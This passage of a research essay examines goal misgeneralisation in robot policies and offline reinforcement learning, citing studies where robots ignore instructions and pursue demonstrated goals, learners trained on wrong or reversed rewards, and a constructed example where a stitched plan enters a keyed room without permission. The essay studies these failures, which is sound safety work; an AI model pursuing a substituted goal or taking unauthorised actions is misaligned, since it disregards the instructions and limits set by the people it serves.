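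Someone could deliberately instruct a model to pursue an unwanted combination of goals, but that would be misuse. Reward could also reinforce such a combination by mistake. In their main experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that reinforcement learning selected between methods a model already had. One model had learned to work forwards through a problem, and another had learned to work both forwards and backwards but used the two methods at random. Reinforcement learning taught the second model which method suited which problem, and its accuracy on harder problems rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. The forward-only model went from 57.0% to 58.3%. If goals behave like methods, a model that can represent more goals gives reinforcement learning more to select from, and whether that does good or harm depends on the reward.

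As the CoinRun agents showed, reward does not determine which option an agent learns when several earn the same amount. The grid programs that Ma and Anand rejected are similarly ambiguous, since a model rewarded for two flips may learn the half-turn instead. In both cases the alternative was simpler than what the trainers wanted and was not a new combination. This is a reason to expect ambiguous training to produce a simple or familiar goal more often than a composed one.

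There is also some evidence that learning to combine behaviours does not make a model combine them unasked. The models that He and colleagues trained only on sequences of operations still did well on problems that called for a single operation. If they had learned to add extra steps habitually, their accuracy on those problems should have fallen. This is weak evidence about goals, because every problem named the operations to perform and had one correct answer. A better test would make the instruction ambiguous or make it conflict with what the training data favour, as experiments on goal selection do.

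A composed objective could still arise when the simplest reading of an instruction is a new combination. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss the word "good", whose meaning depends on what people want from a thing. A good book is good to read, while a good rest leaves one refreshed. Instructions contain many words like this. Suppose the hospital robot has learned "clear" from tables and shelves, where it means removing everything. Told to clear a bed for cleaning, it might remove the patient along with the blankets and pillow. No demonstration served that goal, and a systematic robot would pursue it from any starting point and for any bed. The robot can combine "clear" with "bed", but it lacks the human interests that people rely on to understand what the combination means.

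### When a learner is only partly systematic

Trained networks usually fall somewhere between memorizing fixed combinations and recombining familiar parts freely. This partial systematicity is sometimes safer than full systematicity. A robot that cannot combine "waste" with "patients" will never competently deliver waste to patients. If it receives an odd instruction to do so, it will probably just fail, by stalling or wandering.

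A partly systematic learner may handle one part of an instruction competently and ignore the rest. Yuan and colleagues used another language model to sort their models' answers to problems that combined three functions. Among models without reinforcement learning on combinations, over half of the failures came from ignoring the combination altogether, for instance by analysing only one function. They describe one answer as "not wrong" but missing a function. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, failures from ignoring the combination disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in working out a single function.

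A learner that acts in the world could make the same mistake with a condition. A robot told to deliver medicine unless the patient is asleep might ignore the "unless", deliver the medicine correctly and wake the patient. If other demonstrations had served the simpler goal of delivering medicine whether or not the patient is asleep, this would be a substituted goal, and better combining would prevent the mistake.

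Partial systematicity also makes testing less informative. Woydt and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which come from consistently applying a wrong assumption, from unsystematic ones, which follow no rule. The robot that misunderstands "clear" makes a systematic error, so testers who try a few beds will find it. Unsystematic errors may appear only in particular combinations, which tests can miss. In one episode, the network parsed the same kind of phrase differently when only the words changed. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found a different kind of unevenness in models trained on Countdown. The models reused familiar calculations in arrangements they had never seen, but some arrangements remained much less reliable than others of the same depth.

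If a robot goes wrong in one in every thousand combinations, a test of 200 random combinations will miss the problem about 82% of the time. Success on those 200 would be good evidence about the rest if the robot were systematic, because the same rules would govern them all, but much weaker evidence if it were only partly systematic. However, unsystematic errors are less likely to amount to an objective, because they have no consistent outcome.

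Systematicity can also differ between skills and the understanding of goals. A robot that combines its skills freely but understands only some combinations of conditions could do a great deal while missing some of the limits on what it should do. The Countdown result suggests how such a gap might arise. Practice in combining string functions made a model better at combining skills of a different kind, but it is unknown whether attention to conditions such as "unless" and "only if" transfers as readily. Yuan and colleagues' problems contained no such conditions, and their scoring did not distinguish a competent answer to a different question from any other wrong answer.

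## When the learner pursues a demonstrated goal other than the one it was given

Researchers can test what determines a learner's goal by giving it an instruction that conflicts with the habits in its data. They have done this in small artificial environments, in simulated kitchens and on real robot arms. The learners often performed a task they had seen demonstrated, and performed it well, instead of the one they were given. This is easy to miss, because a learner that completely ignores its goal can still have a high success rate.

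### Reaching a goal by ignoring it

Ghugare and colleagues noticed that the methods they expected to fail at stitching sometimes did a little of it. To find out why, they built a world with five states and two actions, up and right. Two demonstrators supplied the data. The test was to get from state 1 to state 4, which neither demonstrator did in any recording. They trained Decision Transformer, the action-copying model from the maze experiments, ten times with different random seeds.

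Three of the ten runs reached state 4. In each, the model had learned to go up from state 1 whatever the goal was. The recordings always went up from there, so this rule fitted the data, and going up also happened to be right for the new goal. The other seven runs had learned to go right whenever the goal was state 4, whatever the current state was. That rule also fitted the data, but it was wrong in state 1. Ghugare and colleagues confirmed both rules by changing the input the model seemed to ignore and checking that its output stayed the same.

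They then altered the recordings so that the correct action in state 1 depended on the goal, which ruled out the lucky rule. All ten runs failed. In a second world, with seven states, the same kind of change reduced the number of successful runs from ten out of ten to none.

In the first experiment, the only runs that reached the goal were those in which the policy ignored it at the step that mattered. We can't tell whether a policy used its goal even from a success rate of 100%. Suppose everyone who entered the railway at the harbour boarded the same train. A policy could ignore its destination there and still set off correctly for the museum, but it would also board the train if told to wait on the platform.

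Ghugare and colleagues compare this with a known problem in image recognition. A classifier trained mostly on pictures of water birds over water may learn to recognise the water instead of the birds. The fix is to make the classifier ignore the background, but a goal-reaching policy can't safely ignore any of its inputs, because the right action can depend on both the state and the goal.

### Recordings that hardly overlap

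Larger robot policies can go wrong in a similar way. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes three policies trained on many tasks from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million recordings from many separate projects. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead. The spoon task came from one part of the pool, Bridge, while the Coke task occurred only in another, RT-1. The policies had therefore substituted a different demonstrated goal for the one they were given.

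Xing and colleagues trace the problem to the way people assemble such pools. Each project records in its own rooms, with its own cameras and a short list of tasks. They examined 27 collections that developers often train on together. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 occurred in more than one collection, and fewer than 4% of pairs of collections shared any task. The images from different collections also formed separate clusters, whereas the picture sets used to train image models overlap heavily. Because of this separation, which they call fragmentation, a policy can often infer from the background or camera angle which collection a scene resembles, and so predict the task without using the instruction.

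Some collections are fragmented internally. In one from Berkeley, people moved around behind the robot over the course of the recording sessions, so the background changed when the task did. In another, Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally, but independently of the task, so a policy could gain nothing by attending to it.

### How strongly a camera angle predicts a task

Xing and colleagues measure this kind of link with information theory. Let u stand for the things that should determine the action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v for the things that should not, such as the camera angle. The entropy H is the uncertainty about something in bits. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice between four has 2 bits. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits that v reveals about u. To get a number between 0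 and 1, the researchers scale it:

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Suppose someone pools two collections of equal size that share no tasks and no camera angles, and that within each collection the angle has nothing to do with the task. The strength of the link then follows in three steps:

1. Specifying a task in the pool takes 1 bit to say which collection it belongs to, plus the average uncertainty within a collection. So H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2, and the same holds for v.
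2. The camera angle reveals the collection and nothing more about the task, so I(u, v) = 1.
3. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the collections, then H(u) + H(v) = 2 + C/2, which gives Ī = 2/(2 + C/2) = 4/(C + 4).

If each collection has two equally common tasks and two equally common angles, every entropy is 1 bit, so C = 4 and the link is 0.5. With eight of each, also equally common, C = 12 and the link falls to 0.25. With only one task and one angle in each collection, C = 0 and the link is 1, so a policy could fit the recordings perfectly without using the instructions.

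With more variety, the angle still reveals the collection, since I stays at 1 bit however large C becomes, but the policy needs more additional information to identify the task. With eight tasks in each collection, the angle rules out half of the sixteen tasks, and only the instruction specifies which of the other eight to do. A policy that has learned to use instructions to choose among those eight may also use them when it sees a task from an unfamiliar angle, though the formula doesn't guarantee this.

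Overlap weakens the link directly. Suppose each collection has one angle and one task of its own, and half of the recordings in each show a third task. The link is then 0.4 instead of 1. Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit on the link for overlapping collections, and this limit reaches zero when the overlap is complete. Their proof appears to need the extra assumption that each shared item is equally common in both collections. Suppose both collections contain the same two tasks and the same two angles, but one uses the first task and the first angle 99% of the time, and the other uses the second of each 99% of the time. The overlap counts as complete, so the limit is zero, but the link is still about 0.86 because a few shared recordings barely weaken it.

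The formula doesn't explain why the policies relied on images rather than words, since either could identify the collection. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks first learn whatever differs most. The images look very different from one collection to another, while the instructions are similar because most involve picking things up and putting them down. In a simple linear model, doubling the distance between two groups of images roughly doubles how strongly training initially pushes the model to rely on them.

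### Breaking the link in simulation and on a real arm

Xing and colleagues tested the theory with LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm had to put a bowl on a red plate, and the tasks differed in where the bowl started. One collection combined certain starting positions with one range of camera angles, and the other combined different positions with a different range. In the test, they swapped the two ranges.

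People then watched a video of every trial and scored it 1 if the policy clearly attempted the task that went with the camera angle in training, 0.5 if its aim was unclear, for example because it reached between two places, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even unsuccessfully. The average score is the "degree of shortcut learning". Unlike a success rate, it helps distinguish a policy that pursued the wrong task from one that attempted the right task and failed.

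The researchers tested three policies, including π0, a model from Physical Intelligence that had already trained on large amounts of robot data. Widening the range of angles within each collection or moving the two ranges closer together made all three rely less on the shortcut. Adding bowl positions helped the two policies that took instructions as input but not the third, which received only images. As the data improved, the policies stopped using the shortcut before they learned to do the task properly, so for a while they failed. Xing and colleagues chose the angles to capture this transition, so the results show whether each change increases or reduces reliance on the shortcut, but not how often ordinary training data cause the problem.

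More variety in camera angles made results worse in one experiment. The researchers raised the number of angles from two to ten but gave each of the ten tasks its own angle. Success on the swapped test dropped to zero for MiniVLA, a small policy that takes instructions as input. The measured link between angle and task was about 0.46 with two angles and five tasks at each. It rose to 1 with one angle per task, because the angle then identified the exact task.

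Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 40 recordings of a real robot arm putting a bag on a plate. In 20 of them the arm moved a tissue bag, filmed by the left camera, and in the other 20 it moved a snack bag, filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. The researchers then asked the policy for each bag while showing it the view from the camera used for the other bag, with ten trials per condition.

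| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The original recordings | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated images of each scene from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The generated images supplied the missing combinations of bag and camera. Recordings of the third object instead gave the two collections something in common, as Central Station does for the two railway journeys, and the policy still never saw the tissue bag through the right camera during training. Xing and colleagues call such recordings a bridge. The recordings also gave the policy extra practice, which may account for some of the improvement in success, but practice alone would not obviously remove the shortcut. With the bridge, the policy still failed in a quarter of the trials, but it did not go for the wrong bag in any of them.

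In a harder test, each object was paired with a particular camera, tablecloth and position. The researchers cut objects out of the images and pasted them into each other's scenes, which lowered the shortcut degree from 0.8 to 0.25. In simulated Bridge and RT-1 scenes, the same technique lowered the degree only from 1.0 to 0.68, so the policy still mostly attempted the wrong task.

### Asking for another object in the same scene

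Since 2025, several groups have run similar tests on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Ordinary benchmarks reveal little about whether these models use the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version that had them. *InstructMove* (2026) therefore argues that a proper test needs several plausible actions, only one of which fits the instruction.

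In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept LIBERO's scenes but asked models for a different task that was possible in each. π0.5, the successor to π0, completed the requested task in 13.2% of attempts, and in 60.9% it completed the task recorded in that scene. For another model, OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%.

Fang and colleagues tested whether the arms were reaching for the familiar object or only repeating a familiar motion. They removed the object from some of the scenes. Averaged over three models, the arm then touched the requested object in 64.4% of attempts, up from 39.0%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. Removing the object would not have changed a fixed motion, so the object must have been drawing the arm towards it.

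Jiang, Cao and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026). They changed only the name of the object to pick up, and every named object was visible and within reach. They tested π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. The table shows percentages of trials.

| Model and setting | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object | Completed the original task |
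|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

These are competent substituted goals. Asked for the milk, a robot would typically pick up the ketchup and put it neatly in the basket.

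The models did respond to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, GR00T N1.7 completed the original task in only 52.8% of trials, far less often than when the instruction named another object. The words evidently affected whether the robot carried out a pick-up task properly, while the scene largely determined which object it picked up.

Jiang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. A simple classifier could identify the requested object from this activity almost perfectly. That is less surprising than it sounds, because the activity came from the part of each model that processes the instruction's words. Comparing π0.5 before and after fine-tuning is more informative. Before fine-tuning, instructions that named the same object produced similar activity. Afterwards, activity in the middle layers was similar mainly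 when the scene was the same. This fits the idea that fine-tuning on one task per scene taught the model to rely on the scene, but Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the change caused the behaviour.

A small amount of extra data can help. On a real robot arm, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 recordings of one task in each scene and a few recordings of the other tasks. When told to put a cup in a basket, it succeeded in none of ten trials with no recordings of that task, two of ten with one recording, and eight of ten with two recordings. Other tasks improved less steadily, and ten trials is a small sample, but the result is better than one would expect from the measure of the link, given so little overlap.

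A learner can pursue the wrong goal less often without becoming much better at the right one. Fang and colleagues also compared each action with the one a version of the model without instructions would choose, and amplified the difference. For π0.5, this reduced completion of the old task by 24.7 percentage points but raised completion of the requested task by only 8.5 points. Many of the remaining attempts completed neither task.

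### When the policy has to read the instruction

If the problem is that scenes reveal the task, training on scenes that allow many tasks should force a policy to use language. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built on this principle. In its scenes, a policy that sees only the scene is as uncertain about the task as if it were choosing among about 14 equally likely options, compared with fewer than two in LIBERO. The paper also scores separately whether a policy chose the right thing to do and whether it carried it out.

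π0.5 did learn to use the instructions. On the familiar spatial tasks, such as picking the block to the left of another, it made the right choice 99.1% of the time, but only 16.0% with the instruction left blank. When the researchers kept the instructions and swapped the objects' positions, its score fell to 45.5%. π0 fell from 98.2% to zero. Motor skill was not the problem for π0.5, whose score for carrying out the task was nearly as high as its score for choosing it.

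This resembles the seven Decision Transformer runs that used the goal and ignored the state. A policy may have learned to reach for a certain place when given a certain sentence, and so it reaches there even when the block is gone. Guo and colleagues think the policies treat instructions as labels for memorised tasks. The scores don't show where the arm went instead, so some errors could be plain failures.

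New combinations of familiar words also caused errors. In tasks that combined colours, shapes and actions, π0.5's score for choosing correctly fell from 100% to 32.4% on combinations it had not trained on. In a separate experiment with these tasks, doubling the number of recordings raised the scores on both familiar and new combinations but left a gap of about 55 points between them. The researchers also tried a language model that answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene correctly, compared with three for π0.5's own. The robot policy they built on it still did badly when they changed the layout or the wording.

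The strongest evidence that better training can overcome such habits comes from Physical Intelligence's later model, π0.7. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report two tests that deliberately reverse the recorded behaviour. In the recordings, robots clear tables by putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so the researchers asked for rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin. They also asked for food to be moved from the microwave to the fridge, though they had only recorded it being moved from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tests.

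Ai and colleagues attribute the improvement to more varied data and much more detailed prompts. In training, the prompt could include the next small step, how fast and how well the recorded robot had worked, and a picture of what the scene should soon look like. These details supply some of the context that ordinary recordings leave out. π0.7 also was not fine-tuned for particular tasks before these tests, whereas Jiang, Guo and their colleagues tested models after fine-tuning them on much narrower data. A general model that follows instructions well might still lose some of that ability if a user fine-tunes it on a few scenes with one task each.

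### Why the wrong goals were old ones

The object test of Jiang and colleagues has almost the same structure as the railway example. The simulated data contain ten scenes and ten target objects, with six of the objects in each scene. That makes 60 pairs of scene and target, but the recordings cover only ten, one for each scene. For each of the other 50, the recordings include the scene and show the object being picked up elsewhere, but never show that object being picked up in that scene. A learner has to handle these pairs by stitching or some other form of combinatorial generalisation.

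When a policy can't bridge such a gap, it can still act competently, because the scene matches recordings of something else. At the harbour, a learner that can't connect its position to the museum may still have learned exactly how to get to the airport. The separation between recordings therefore both makes stitching necessary and provides a substitute goal. A policy that ignores its instruction can only respond to the scene, so it will tend to pursue a goal that someone demonstrated in a similar scene rather than invent a new one.

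The results fit this account. In the simulated tests, the learner tried to reach either the requested or the original object in 97.8% to 99.5% of trials. The remaining 2% or so includes attempts to reach any other target and all cases of plain confusion. On the real robots, this remainder was up to about 8% of trials.

However, these experiments could hardly have revealed a composed objective about the route. The researchers recorded which object the arm went for and whether it finished the task, so an arm that always took a path over the glassware would have scored the same as one that avoided it. Current models are also weak at following instructions about the route. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, and found current models consistently limited at the second kind. The paper suggests that this is because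 each recording has a single instruction, which describes the task but not the changing movements within it.

π0.7's reversed tasks come closest to a new goal. When it moves food from the microwave to the fridge, it does something that no recording of that task showed, but only because a person asked for it. It would be evidence of an unintended composed objective if the robot kept returning food to the fridge after someone had asked for a hot meal. None of these studies reports anything like that.

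## What reward labels, data coverage and lost context do to a joined plan

Unlike the robots in the previous section, which often ignored their instructions, many offline learners receive none. Instead, someone attaches a reward to each recorded step, and the learner joins fragments into whatever behaviour should collect the most reward. In tests, learners given a wrong reward often don't pursue a wrong objective from every starting point, even if they stitch well, mainly because offline learners also avoid what their recordings don't cover.

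### Penalties for unfamiliar actions

Most offline learners use pessimism to guard against overvaluing unrecorded actions, such as crossing the tracks at Central Station. Pessimism means giving low values to actions that the data cover poorly. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with online learning, where designers often raise the value of unfamiliar actions so that the learner will try them and see what happens. An offline learner can't test actions during training, so raising their values would only lead it to choose actions with little evidence behind them.

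A well-known version, by Jin, Yang and Wang, subtracts a penalty c in every value update:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − c(s, a) + expected value of the next state

The penalty shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the data at that state. If it were exactly 1/√n, the penalty would be 0.1 for an action recorded 100 times and 0.5 for one recorded four times. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly.

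### Learning to hop from reversed rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that pessimism can lead a method to learn the intended behaviour even when the reward labels are wrong. They took standard recordings of simulated robots and replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. One robot, the one-legged hopper, earns its true reward mainly by staying upright and moving forward, so reversed rewards should teach it to fall over or go backwards. A pessimistic method called ATAC learned to hop forward anyway, and scored higher than when it was trained on the true rewards.

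The table gives ATAC's scores under the true reward, on a scale where 100 is about expert level. "Medium" recordings come from one partly trained policy, and "mixed" recordings come from many policies of varying quality.

| Recordings | Average in the data | Cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Two-legged walker, expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.8 |
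| Hopper, mixed | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Running robot, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |

The hopper trained on the medium recordings with reversed rewards stayed up for an average of 998 of a possible 1,000 steps. The hopper in the recordings averaged 457, and the one that ATAC trained on true rewards averaged 808.

This happens because a recording stops when the hopper falls. Near a fall, the data are about to run out, so pessimism gives a low value to whatever comes next. Suppose the learner values each step outside the data at −2, with γ = 0.9. Leaving the data for good is then worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. If the reversed reward makes each step of hopping worth −1, hopping forever is worth −10, so the learner does better to keep hopping. If it instead valued each step outside the data at −0.5, leaving would be worth −5, and it would do better to fall.

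Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct", but it is not specific to falling. If the recordings continued after a fall, a robot lying on the floor would also be within the data. The researchers therefore removed the moment of each fall from the hopper and walker recordings when they changed the rewards. They also tried a few strengths of pessimism and chose the one that gave the best true score. The learner therefore had some help from people who knew the task, though far less than a correct reward would have given.

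Their theorem says that a learner will do nearly as well as possible despite a wrong reward if three conditions hold:

1. The data include every state and action that the best policy would visit.
2. The learner is sufficiently pessimistic, and has enough data.
3. Among the policies that stay within the data, any that does nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward also does well on the true one.

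The third condition, which the paper calls positive data bias, holds perfectly when the best policy made all the recordings, because copying that policy is then the only way to stay within the recorded data. It can also hold for poor recordings if the bad runs end early. In further tests on 15 robot-arm tasks, a success ended the run and a failure ran for 500 steps. No step had a negative reward under the reversed reward, so the recorded failures generally collected more reward than the successes. ATAC still learned to insert a peg into a hole in 92% of attempts, compared with 82% with the true reward and 58% for cloning. The learner can treat a finished task as a state in which it stays forever, whereas the data run out at the end of a failure.

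By the definitions used so far, the hopper with reversed rewards pursued a substituted goal. The labels rewarded the opposite of hopping, but it did what the recorded robots had been doing. This was harmless because those robots were doing something useful. Li and colleagues warn that if the data are biased against what the user wants, even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour. They add that a learner could pick up racial or gender bias from recorded decisions, and that changing the reward would not easily correct it.

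### More joins, less protection

The running robot in the table never falls, and all its recordings have the same length, so staying within the data doesn't favour the better runs. With reversed rewards ATAC scored 41.0, almost exactly the medium runner's recorded average of 40.7, so it had probably learned to run like the weaker of the two demonstrators. The mixed hopper data have a different problem, because they come from many policies and a hopper can stay upright in many ways.

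Li and colleagues estimate the bias of a dataset by dividing the best possible score by the difference between that score and the lowest score that a wrong reward produces. If the best possible score is 100, the estimated bias is 11.8 for the medium hopper data, 1.9 for the mixed hopper data and 1.7 for the running robot data.

Removing the falls from the walker's medium recordings was evidently enough to make conservative Q-learning (CQL), another pessimistic method, fail whatever the rewards were. With the true rewards, CQL scored 81.4 on the original recordings but only 2.1 once the researchers had removed the falls. Its score of 2.0 with zero rewards therefore doesn't show that the zero rewards caused the failure.

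Narrow data leave little room for a composed objective. If a learner can stay within the recordings only by closely copying whole demonstrations, it would have to leave the data to serve a new objective, and pessimism penalises that. Every shared waypoint weakens this protection by adding routes. Two recordings that never meet offer two routes. If they share ten waypoints on the way to the same place, the learner can choose between two fragments on each of eleven stretches, which gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 routes. Every step of every route is in the data, so a penalty for unfamiliar actions rules out none of them. The learner then chooses among them by reward, and a wrong reward can do much more harm than it could with two routes. The survival instinct therefore helps least with the varied data that make stitching useful.

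The paper also derives a safety guarantee. If the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within those states, then a sufficiently pessimistic learner will rarely leave them, whatever rewards it is trained on. The researchers tested a simple version by deleting every unsafe step from the recordings of 16 navigation and pushing tasks. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, while the best specialised safety method for each task did so on seven. On the four circling tasks, ATAC's safety violations were 2.8 to 6 times the limit.

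The guarantee applies to each state separately, so it doesn't protect against a composed objective that concerns the whole route. When the hospital robot passes a ward of sleeping patients six times, every state it enters is one that an ordinary delivery would include. A pessimistic learner could therefore behave this way without violating the guarantee.

### A wrong label that selects a join

Real reward errors are usually less drastic than a reversed sign. Many rewards come from a model that has learned from people's choices between pairs of recordings, and such models make mistakes on individual steps. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, show how one mistake can create a route. Their example has four recordings:

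- 1→3→5
- 1→4→6
- 2→4→5
- 2→4→6

The best route from state 1 is the recorded one, 1→3→5. The true reward for the step from 4 to 5 is 2, but the reward model predicts 3, which makes 1→4→5 look better. A value learner takes this route, although no single recording contains all of it. A learner that copies actions and conditions on the total reward uses only the recordings that start from state 1, so it keeps to 1→3→5. Pessimism about unfamiliar actions doesn't prevent the value learner's mistake, because both steps of the bad route are in the data.

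Tu and colleagues conclude that a weak ability to stitch can be a safeguard when rewards are unreliable, but their benchmark results support a compromise more than they support weak stitching. On nine sets of recordings of walking and running robots, with rewards learned from human choices, Decision Transformer, which stitches poorly, averaged 67.5 and implicit Q-learning averaged 73.3. Their own method, which starts close to the recorded runs and gives the learned values more influence as training goes on, averaged 82.9.

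These averages don't show that wrong joins caused the lower scores. Some of the datasets are also a poor test of reward errors. On the medium hopper recordings, the new method scored 90.7 with its learned rewards, while ATAC had scored 94.0 with no rewards. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) checks for this problem by first training on zero, random and reversed rewards, and treats a dataset as unsuitable for studying reward learning if a learner does well with them. *SR-Reward* (2025) deliberately uses the fact that a learner can do well without accurate rewards. It builds a reward purely from where an expert went, lowers it for states and actions further away, and obtains competitive policies.

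Some methods rely on the reward even more directly to choose which trajectories to join. *DiffStitch* (2024) picks a low-reward trajectory and a high-reward one at random and generates a link from the first to the second. This improved several offline learners. But if the high reward is a labelling mistake, the method would generate links to the mislabelled trajectory from across the dataset.

### Copying luck

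A correct reward can mislead a learner too. A run may have earned a high reward because of a good decision or because of luck, and the recording doesn't show which. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between three actions, each of which appears in a third of the recordings. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average. One of these gambles pays 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average to −2.5.

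Suppose that someone asks Decision Transformer for a reward of 1. Among the recordings that earned exactly 1, two thirds show the safe action and one third show the gamble. A learner that copies them in these proportions can expect

⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. The trained Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 at best. CQL, which averages a gamble's wins and losses, always took the safe action and scored 1.

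Paster and colleagues prove when this kind of copying is reliable, assuming unlimited data and a perfect model. If z is the goal, the condition is

p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, z)

In words, knowing that a run achieved the goal must not change the odds of what happened after each action. The gamble violates this condition because every gamble that earned 1 was a win. The condition can also fail when the goal is to reach a state. If a train only sometimes continues to the depot, a recording of a passenger who ended up there does not show a reliable way to reach it.

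*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) shows that the loss can be large even in a world where chance hardly matters. In a made-up example, a lottery ticket pays 100 once in a hundred times and otherwise nothing, while an alternative always pays 10. A learner asked for 100 will always buy a ticket, because every recording with that return shows someone buying one, and its expected return is 1. The paper also shows that return-conditioned supervised learning can recover the best policy in a world without chance.

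A planner that joins fragments can produce a plan that depends on several pieces of luck at once. Suppose a railway has some tight connections, which passengers catch one time in five, and three passengers each caught a different one. A planner that joins the three fragments predicts a very fast journey. Each passenger needed only one lucky connection, but the joined journey needs all three, so if the connections are independent it will work only once in 125 attempts. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tackles the problem by training separate models of the agent's choices and the world's responses. A planner can then hold the choices fixed and check whether the plan still works when the world's responses are unfavourable.

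Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, groups the recordings so that knowing a run's group does not help predict chance events. It then uses a group's average reward as the policy's target, instead of a single run's reward. On the board game Connect Four it scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for Decision Transformer and 0.61 for CQL. On the number puzzle 2048 the scores were 0.81, 0.57 and 0.70. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) warns that a different approach, which describes each run with learned variables, does not remove the problem, because those variables can still contain information about chance outcomes that the policy cannot reliably reproduce.

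*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) argues that the failures of copying successful runs arise when the criterion for success differs from what the designer really measures. In the gambling example, earning exactly 1 is a different aim from earning as much as possible on average. When the criterion and the measure agree, copying successful runs improves a policy cautiously. For example, if two equally common actions succeed 90% and 30% of the time, the better one appears in three quarters of the successful runs. A learner that copies those runs succeeds 75% of the time, up from 60% in the data.

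A learner that copies a lucky success usually fails, because it cannot make the lucky event happen again. If it always buys lottery tickets, an observer might still suspect that it likes risk. Asking it for a reward of 10 instead of 100 would settle this, since it should then take the sure payment.

### An entrance that needs a key

Hidden context in recordings can also make a join unsafe. In a constructed example with two demonstrators, a visitor goes A→B→D, and a member of staff who holds a key goes K→B→C. Entering C gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other step gives 0, and γ = 0.9. The door to C is unlocked, but only people with a key have permission to enter. The learner values each state by its best recorded action.

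If the state records only the location, B is a shared waypoint. Its value is 1 because someone went from there into C, so A's value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the state also records who has a key, B becomes two states. The only recorded step from B without a key leads to D, so that state has a value of 0, and so does A.

| Position | Value if the state omits the key | Value if the state records the key |
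|---|---|---|
| B, with a key | 1 | 1 |
| B, without a key | 1 | 0 |
| K | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A | 0.9 | 0 |

With the first description, a learner that starts at A walks into C without permission. With the second, the join disappears.

Pessimism would not prevent the unauthorised entry if the state omits the key. The penalty for unfamiliar actions would then be the same for staff and visitors on the step from B to C, and a thousand trips by staff would shrink it almost to nothing. Subtracting reward for unauthorised entry would not help either, because a reward that depends only on the location and the action can't distinguish staff from visitors. If the state records the key, the penalty applies in full to visitors without one, because nobody in the data has taken that step without a key. Whether an action lies within the data therefore depends on how the designer describes the state.

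C was the staff member's goal, so the learner has adopted a demonstrated goal without the condition that made it acceptable. If the designer wanted people without keys to go to D, this is a substituted goal. The learner would go into C just as readily with a key, so it is not seeking unauthorised entry. A learner with a composed objective might, for example, leave behind a key it could easily have picked up, and keep doing so from other starting points. If the door were locked, the learner would follow the same values to B and get stuck there, which would be a plain failure.

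### Restoring the history without losing the joins

Giving the learner its whole history would remove the need to list every relevant fact. The histories A, B and K, B are different, so the unsafe join disappears, but so do nearly all the useful ones. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023) point out in *Offline RL with Observation Histories* that two runs almost never have the same history. Their bound on the learner's shortfall grows with the number of possible histories, and ten possible observations give 10²⁰ sequences of length 20.

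They propose learning a short summary of the history that keeps only what matters for choosing actions. Two histories τ and τ′ get similar summaries if this distance between them is small:

d(τ, τ′) = |r(τ) − r(τ′)| + W(P(τ), P(τ′))

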